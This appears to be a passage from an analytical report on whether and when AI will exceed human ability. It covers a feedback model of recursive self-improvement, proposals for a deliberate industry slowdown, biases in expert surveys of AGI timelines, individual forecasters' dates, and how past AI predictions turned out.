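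AI need not reach any particular level of ability to cross the threshold of R = 1, and fast progress does not show that it has crossed. A laboratory with more money and staff can move quickly while R is below 1, and another can cross the threshold without any visible change at first. METR's factor of two is therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. To determine that, researchers would have to estimate the feedback and the rising difficulty over several generations of models.

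The length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can compound. Even with unlimited research effort, an extra gain can multiply by at most R in each cycle. If R is 1.5 and a new generation arrives every six months, the gain can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year.

Amplification can also end. In Burtsev's main example, ability is 0 for today's systems and 1 at the limit of the current research approach, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. At ability x, σ is 2/(1 − x), which rises from 2 today to 4 at AGI and 10 at ASI. If the feedback χa stays at 5, R falls from 2.5 today to 1.25 at AGI and drops below 1 once ability passes 0.6, before ASI. If the feedback stays at 12, R is still 1.2 at ASI. AI could reach ASI in either case, because ordinary research continues when R is below 1, but in the first case progress from 0.6 to 0.8 would have no self-sustaining boost.

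These results depend entirely on assumed numbers. Burtsev picked illustrative values for the positions of AGI and ASI and for the rate at which research gets harder, and presents the scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. A scientific breakthrough could also move the limit. The model is most useful for showing what to measure and how competing laboratories can sustain each other's progress. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's, neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, which is enough to sustain it.

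### Deliberate slowdown

The people who build AI could also decide to slow down, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their systems.

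Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss. Loss doesn't capture what models learn through reinforcement learning, and developers could change the measured loss by changing how they train or test. A limit on loss might also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A limit on the computation in a single training run would similarly miss some capable models, given how little computation some of the most capable Claude models needed.

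Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest restricting how companies use their chips. In one of their examples, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable. Under their plan, companies would shift computing power from this work to serving customers and safety research, and independent auditors would verify how it is divided. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

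Unlike the other obstacles, a deliberate slowdown could stop progress at any level, including well below human general ability. It is also the easiest obstacle to reverse. A company that slows down falls behind any rival that does not, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would gradually let more people build a forbidden system. Larsen and Dean consider a one-year delay too short to be safe, and would use the year to establish a more durable policy.

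## Surveys and forecasts

Nobody can calculate how likely each of these obstacles is to hold, so any estimate of whether and when machines will exceed people depends partly on judgement. Surveys collect the judgements of many informed people, and some individuals publish their own.

### Whether it will happen at all

Most surveys ask when AI will match or exceed human ability, but a few let people answer "never". In 2006, the organisers of a conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never" and 50 chose "more than 50 years". Müller and Bostrom (2016) published these answers with their own survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

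In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, 170 people answered questions about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Only 4% said the probability of such machines would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. Opinion had not necessarily changed since 2006, when the question was about simulating every aspect of intelligence, which is a higher bar than doing most jobs. Almost 18% said that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, which is hard to reconcile with only about 1% saying that its probability would never reach 10%.

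They also asked a question close to Chalmers's second premise: if such machines existed, how likely was it that others would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years? The median answer was 75% overall, 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, and 50% among the most-cited AI authors.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%.

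The institute's definition of AGI is stricter than the one in *From AGI to ASI*. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The other 20% therefore includes futures in which a machine this capable exists but costs too much, or in which the panel cannot agree.

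In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold this view and still be confident that other methods will produce it.

### When, and for which milestone

The table gives the date by which each group saw an even chance of its milestone.

| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Even chance by |
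|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from three conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of top authors | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 published AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 published AI researchers | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
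| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | Its definition of AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

The last two rows are conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of it falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The experts gave conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, around 2057. This figure is rough because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

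Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Their own respondents gave dates about 28 years ahead, and the researchers in 2023 and the experts in 2026 both gave dates 24 years ahead. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 do not fit this pattern, but the pattern is still a reason to suspect that some people say "25 years" when they mean "not soon, but perhaps in my lifetime".

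In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic asked about a narrower milestone, whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected this, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. A machine could make such a discovery and still be far from general ability, since skill at research doesn't guarantee skill at other work.

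### All tasks and all occupations

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by AI Impacts, shows that wording can change forecasts. The surveyed researchers' combined forecasts gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecasts didn't reach an even chance until 2116.

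The date forecast for machines to be able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for them to do every task better than humans. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

Part of the explanation may be that the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which remind people of everything a job involves. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that an occupation includes being trusted and held responsible. None of this obviously explains the 69-year gap, and quoting either date alone as what AI researchers expect would be misleading.

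The answer format also affects forecasts. In these surveys, researchers' answers implied later dates when they were asked for the probability by a fixed year than when they were asked for the year matching a fixed probability. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction, asking for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage changed the median estimate about 750,000-fold.

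Readers can also misunderstand a question that the respondents understood. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that reality most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. According to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers objected. A predicted share can be very different from a probability. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.

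### Who answers, and when

A survey can also mislead if people with one view are more likely to reply. Suppose 30% of researchers expect machines to exceed people by 2040. If a fifth of that group reply but only a tenth of the others do, the group will make up 46% of respondents. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm.

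In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the people invited from the AGI conferences replied, but only 10% of those from the Greek AI association did. Yet all four groups' median dates for human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050, although one group came from a conference with many critics of bold claims about AI. The groups differed much more on whether machines would go on to surpass every human.

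According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers across the first three. The panel's superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. By contrast, commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) point out that such leaders are selected for high concern. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

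Professional interest can also bias answers. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is spending billions of dollars on superintelligence, calls it "in sight". But employees of AI companies also see models that outsiders do not. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading laboratories are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. A wish to attract investors does not easily explain the petition's request. Still, the number of signatures does not show how many people read the petition and declined to sign.

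A University College London survey found more uncertainty among those closest to the technology than among its public promoters, according to Tech Brew (2025). Anthropic's staff seem to be an exception. But most AI researchers do not build the largest models, so the two surveys probably describe different people.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. The institute's panel answered before OpenAI's October 2026 release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert expected the longest time horizon in METR's tests, at an 80% success rate, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Respondents to a 2026 survey of national security leaders also revised their predictions within months, according to the lead author, quoted in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

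Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If governments acted on that view, this would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, and forecasts that assume undisturbed progress would no longer apply.

### Forecasts by individuals

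In a 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress supports the first prediction better than the second, because much of AI research is code and experiments that a computer can score, while little of the work in teaching or diplomacy can be scored that way.

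Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gives some of the reasoning. The Industrial Revolution required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower, and very capable AI would similarly be one of many changes needed to transform the economy. This argument is stronger against rapid automation of the economy than against machines exceeding human ability, since a machine could be better than every lawyer before any court allowed it to argue a case.

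Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group that bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizons. One of its milestones is an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast date for AGI during 2025, then moved it earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic, according to FutureSearch (2026). The intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all, according to the title of an update the group published in November, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

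These dates refer to different events. To compare forecasters, FutureSearch used a common definition of AGI, the automation of most purely cognitive work at better quality, speed and cost than people, but conceded that this definition was a stretch for some of them. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 (quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Erdil's 20% has the same deadline, but the two estimates are compatible, because an AI might be able to build its successor while research gets harder so fast that no explosion follows.

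### How past forecasts turned out

Early forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists in which 17% expected human-level AI in about 20 years. Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to evaluate, and some have predicted success too early and others too late.

| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion | By 1968 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
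| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists | Within five years, or perhaps ten | In the Swedish screening trial published in 2026, radiologists still decided whom to call back |
| AI researchers, 2016: robots will fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots had not done so by then |
| AI researchers, 2016: AI will write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
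| AI researchers, 2016: AI will match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A model beat the top human score on a past competition in 2025 |
| Nate Silver, 2025: AI will match top human forecasters | 10 to 15 years | AI teams nearly tied with professionals in 2026 |

On the last question, the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed with Silver and expected one to two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen's forecast was much closer. In this small selection, the forecast dates were too late for text and mathematics and too early for physical work and medical practice. That fits the pattern in which machines learn fastest where they can practise easily and check their answers. It also suggests that a single date for "all tasks" hides large errors in opposite directions.

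Questions fixed in advance test forecasters more fairly than a list of past predictions, which favours memorable mistakes. One survey asked such questions about AI progress during 2025. The median forecasts were mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much attention the public would give AI. The same group's median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their success only slightly supports that date, because predicting a test score a year ahead mostly requires extending a trend, whereas predicting general ability also requires knowing which abilities the tests leave out.

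The direction of forecast revisions may be more informative than the dates. The researchers' date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Patel's timelines also became much shorter. Stephanie Chan, another signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress surprised her again every few months, however often she updated her predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, so repeated surprises in one direction are some reason to think that the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 are too late, at least for work that a machine can check. But the forecasters of 1958 and 1972 made predictions that were too early, and a few years of fast progress do not rule out another stall.
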